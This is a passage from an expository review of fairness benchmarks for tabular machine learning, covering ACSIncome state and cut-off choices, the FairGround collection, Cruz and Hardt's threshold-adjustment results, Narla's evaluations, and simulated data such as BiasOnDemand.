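### Which state do papers choose?

Because a national file is large, many researchers use data from only one or two states, chosen for different reasons. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which proposes a synthetic data generator, ranks the states by the difference in base rates between groups and uses Utah and Alabama. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses Alabama, because its gap is among the largest, and reports in a footnote that results from other states were consistent. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes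 to Kernel Methods* (2025) uses Montana because a small state keeps the computation manageable.

Picking the state with the largest gap resembles splitting age at 25 in German Credit, but it causes a different problem. ACSIncome includes 22,268 people from Alabama, so the gap between men and women there has a margin of error of only about 1 point. The gap is real but unusually large, so an intervention has more to remove in Alabama than in most states.

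Papers also change the income cut-off. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which studies anonymised data, uses the whole country and sets the cut-off at the median by default, while Angelozzi and Arcolezi use the median in Utah. Two papers can therefore both report results "on ACSIncome" even though their samples share no people and they define the label differently.

### Forty-four datasets

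All the census tasks come from one survey. *Bias Begins with Data* uses a broader collection, FairGround, which contains 44 datasets and was released in October 2025. Combining each dataset with its protected attributes, alone or in pairs, gives 136 test cases. The experiment compared seven interventions with a logistic regression without any intervention. Two change the data, four change the training and one changes the outputs. With five random splits for each case, the experiment produced 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

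For each intervention, the paper subtracts the plain logistic regression's score from the intervention's score on the same split, using two measures of predictive performance and two of the gap between groups. Many of the differences were 0.01 or less, which the paper takes to mean that the interventions were ineffective. That is reasonable for the gaps but not for performance, where a small change is good.

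No method consistently ranked first. Learning fair representations, adversarial debiasing and a grid search over fairness penalties tended to rank well, but their positions varied widely between cases. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that predicts the protected attribute, often reduced the gap between groups but lost a lot of accuracy.

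Three of the seven methods did not have the smallest gap in true positive rates on any of the familiar datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), but each had the smallest gap on at least one dataset in the full collection.

Five splits may be too few to distinguish a method's effect from chance. For this reason, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which builds on Cooper and colleagues' experiments, warns against choosing between a few individual models.

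### What predicts whether an intervention works?

*Bias Begins with Data* also looks for properties of a dataset that predict how much an intervention will help. For each intervention, it trains a random forest to predict the change in the gap from measurements of the datasets, such as the share of missing values, the sizes of the groups and the difference in base rates.

How well the other columns predict the protected attribute, measured by AUC, mattered most on average and influenced every method. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended more on the mix of column types, such as the share of yes-or-no columns.

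This makes sense because a method meant to hide people's sex has to alter every column that acts as a proxy for it. A method tuned to the separate "husband" and "wife" values in Adult could behave differently on ACSIncome, where one value covers both.

However, the evidence is weaker than 136 cases suggest, because many of the 44 datasets share a source. Ten come from folktables, four are versions of German Credit, four of Bank Marketing and three of COMPAS. Counting each source once leaves 22, three of them simulated. A random forest can also show that a property helps predict the result without showing whether it makes an intervention work better or worse.

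FairGround used an algorithm to pick 22 cases between which the interventions' results varied as much as possible, so that researchers could test methods on a diverse set. Three of the 22 use the same 1,000 German loans. Their protected attributes and encodings differ somewhat, which may partly explain why their results do too. But results on small datasets are noisy, and noise can also produce such differences, so being selected doesn't show that a dataset poses a new challenge.

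### Can anything beat adjusted thresholds?

Threshold adjustment changes a model's outputs by giving each group its own threshold, the lowest score that leads to the favourable prediction. In 2021 Ding and colleagues conjectured that no other method would do better on their tasks, as long as the adjustment started from the best ordinary model.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to test this. They combined four kinds of model with five other interventions where the software allowed it, which gave 20 methods including the plain models. They trained each method with 50 settings on each of the five census tasks, using four racial groups. They then repeated everything with only White and Black people and ran one more test on MEPS, a US survey of medical care.

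Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had made threshold adjustment look worse than it is. One was that earlier papers often adjusted thresholds until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, then compared the result with methods that left a small gap. Cruz and Hardt instead allow an equalized odds difference up to a chosen limit, so they can compare two methods at the same gap.

The other mistake was to compare methods built on different models. A new method may look better only because it started from a more accurate model. To check this, Cruz and Hardt reverse the intervention, which they call unprocessing. They keep the fair model's scores but choose whatever thresholds give the highest accuracy. Here is a hypothetical example:

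| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model A | 80% | 0.30 |
| Fairness method B | 76% | 0.05 |
| B after unprocessing | 78% | 0.27 |
| A with adjusted thresholds | 77% | 0.05 |

At first nobody can rank A and B, because one is more accurate and the other is fairer. Unprocessing shows that A has the better scores. Once A's thresholds are adjusted so that its gap matches B's, A is also more accurate than B.

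On every task, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every gap size, within the margins of error. One of the better competing methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees.

Theory helps explain why. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates from the available columns, accepting a lower-scoring person over a higher-scoring one in the same group adds errors without any benefit, so a threshold within each group is close to the best rule. Researchers have constructed counterexamples for particular kinds of models and penalties, but none appeared among the 11,000 models.

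This finding has some limits. Hardt helped to invent threshold adjustment. Also, all six datasets come from US government surveys. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness intervention and then unprocessed, so a researcher who trains only plain models might do slightly worse. The results on MEPS, the smallest dataset, had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt left out German Credit because of its size, age and coding errors. It has only 1,000 loans, so a model trained on it is much less likely to produce scores near the best possible.

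The method also requires the decision-maker to know each person's group and openly apply different standards, which the law may not allow. Exact equality can require random decisions, so two people with identical records can get different predictions.

No method consistently performed best in FairGround, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. But FairGround applied its output-adjustment method to a logistic regression instead of the most accurate model available, and it ranked methods on one measure at a time. It also isn't clear which output-adjustment method it used, because the text describes group-specific thresholds while a results table lists calibrated equalized odds, a different method. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark on artificial data provides better independent support for Cruz and Hardt, since its results also favoured methods that adjust outputs.

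### Eight evaluations of one method

Cruz and Hardt compared threshold adjustment with competing methods. Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) tested whether it reduces the gap at all on different kinds of data. The study used Fairlearn's version of the method in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care, education and a dataset from FairGround. The FairGround dataset turned out to be the law school data again, so there are seven sources.

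Threshold adjustment narrowed the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model where the difference started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. On its face, this makes the method much less dependable than Cruz and Hardt's results suggest.

Most of the failures came from very small groups. The COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compares the most favoured group with the least favoured one, however small they are. The table shows the gap before and after the adjustment, first with all groups and then with only those with at least 30 people in the test set.

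| Dataset and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 to 0.714 | 0.385 to 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 to 0.714 | 0.202 to 0.163 |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 0.857 to 0.571 | 0.361 to 0.200 |
| ACSIncome, logistic regression | 0.301 to 0.348 | 0.301 to 0.114 |
| ACSIncome, random forest | 0.290 to 0.193 | 0.276 to 0.177 |
| ACSIncome, boosted trees | 0.302 to 0.373 | 0.302 to 0.078 |

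Without the tiny groups, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. Dropping those groups from the measure doesn't show that the method treats them well, because one or seven people are too few to tell.

The remaining failure involved a random forest trained on data from 395 students. Narla had chosen the thresholds using the same rows that trained the model. A random forest can classify its training rows almost perfectly, so thresholds that suit those rows may not suit new people. With thresholds chosen using separate rows, the gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. Cruz and Hardt had used separate rows and limited their main tests to the four largest racial groups, so the two studies don't really conflict.

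There is weaker evidence that the method harms models that are already nearly fair. In one of the three cases, the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two come from a set of agricultural loans, where the gap for boosted trees rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Before the adjustment, that model predicted default for only about 2% of businesses, so it could hardly have shown a large gap. Afterwards it predicted default for 16% to 19% of them, although only 5% defaulted. The software had been set to weight both kinds of outcome equally, which alone could have widened the gap. Narla acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from that of the method.

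The study's consumer loan data show that a model can score well on fairness and still produce bad results. Before the adjustment, boosted trees flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest quarter. The adjustment brought the ratio almost to 1, but it did so by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the actual default rate.

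### Which findings carry over?

The trade-off between gaps and accuracy appears on almost every kind of data. Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM, their model trained on artificial tables, on 120 census tasks, one for each combination of five labels, three protected attributes and eight states. Compared with the best ordinary model of the same type, FairTFM reduced the gaps by 32% to 75% and lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%. Results on 12 tasks from older datasets, including Adult and German Credit, followed the same pattern.

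The direction of some gaps carries over too. Boosted trees correctly identify a larger share of White than of Black high earners on both Adult and ACSIncome:

| Data | People | White true positive rate | Black true positive rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Adult, 1994 | 49,531 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 1,599,229 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor 24 years of social change removes such gaps. They contrast this with face recognition, where a perfect system is possible in principle and more pictures can reduce errors for everyone. Nobody can predict a person's income with certainty from ten columns, however many rows there are. The table doesn't show that the gap grew, because the estimate for 1994 is imprecise and $50,000 marks a different point in the income distribution in each year.

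The size of an effect usually doesn't carry over to other datasets, and neither does the ranking of most methods. For example, the method called learning fair representations barely narrowed the national gap in Ding and colleagues' test, and Cruz and Hardt found that it could achieve small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy, yet it tended to rank well in FairGround. A researcher could recommend or reject the method depending on which of these results they cited.

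Of the findings about methods, the success of threshold adjustment seems the most likely to hold on other datasets. Threshold adjustment has matched or beaten other methods on large tables where a well-trained model is available and each group has many people. However, users have to set the exact thresholds again for each new population.

### How good are the replacements?

ACSIncome is a better dataset than Adult, but its task is about as contrived, and it doesn't test fairness in general. It covers only the United States, which Ding and colleagues call an obvious limitation. They kept $50,000 as the default income threshold so that ACSIncome could stand in for Adult, but users can change the threshold.

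ACSIncome is also starting to circulate in different versions, as the older datasets do. Ding and colleagues give two totals for the national 2018 data, 1,664,500 and 1,599,229 people, and Narla reports 1,589,032. These differences are small compared with the effects of choosing a different state or cut-off, but they show that a new dataset can also be poorly documented.

FairGround covers more subjects, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States, according to *Bias Begins with Data*. The country table behind that figure adds up to 47 datasets, but the paper lists 44, of which 25 (57%) are American. Most of the others come from Portugal and Germany, usually as several versions of the same data, and none comes specifically from Africa or Latin America.

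German Credit has no obvious successor. The Taiwanese card default data in FairGround cover 30,000 customers and record their sex. Narla found that models' error rates on these data differed by less than 0.02 between men and women before any intervention, which leaves little to improve. Narla also used a larger set of consumer loans, but had to compare borrowers by income band. FairGround's US mortgage data include sex and race, but such data record whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid.

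### Simulated data

The labels in real data may also be wrong, which a larger sample can't fix. Bao, Zhou and colleagues describe in *It's COMPASlicated* how this happens in criminal justice. Researchers want to know who committed another crime, but the data record who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. People held in jail can't be re-arrested, so their outcomes are missing, much as German Credit lacks the applicants the bank refused.

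As Fabris and colleagues report, Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations as an alternative for testing methods. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules that produce the data and so knows the truth behind every label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women are qualified for a loan, but the records wrongly list 100 of the qualified women as unqualified. Two models then look very different depending on which labels a researcher uses:

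| Model | Equalized odds difference, recorded labels | Equalized odds difference, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone who is qualified | 0.14 | 0 |
| Copies the records | 0 | 0.25 |

The second model is perfectly accurate and fair when measured against the recorded labels, but it rejects a quarter of the women who are qualified according to the true labels. No experiment on Adult could detect such an error, because nobody has the true incomes to compare with the recorded ones.

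Angelozzi and Arcolezi already use a simulator of this kind, BiasOnDemand, alongside Adult and ACSIncome. They use it to bias only the label, make the groups unequal in size, bias one column, and strengthen that column's relationship to the others. Changing one condition at a time lets a researcher identify which kind of bias makes a method fail, which is very hard with survey data.

Some artificial datasets are designed less carefully. The three in FairGround have only four columns each, and Fabris and colleagues generally left such toy datasets out of their survey because these have no connection to real processes. Researchers can also write a simulation that contains exactly the bias their new method removes. A fair test needs simulations designed by someone else and based on errors that lenders, courts or survey interviewers are known to make.
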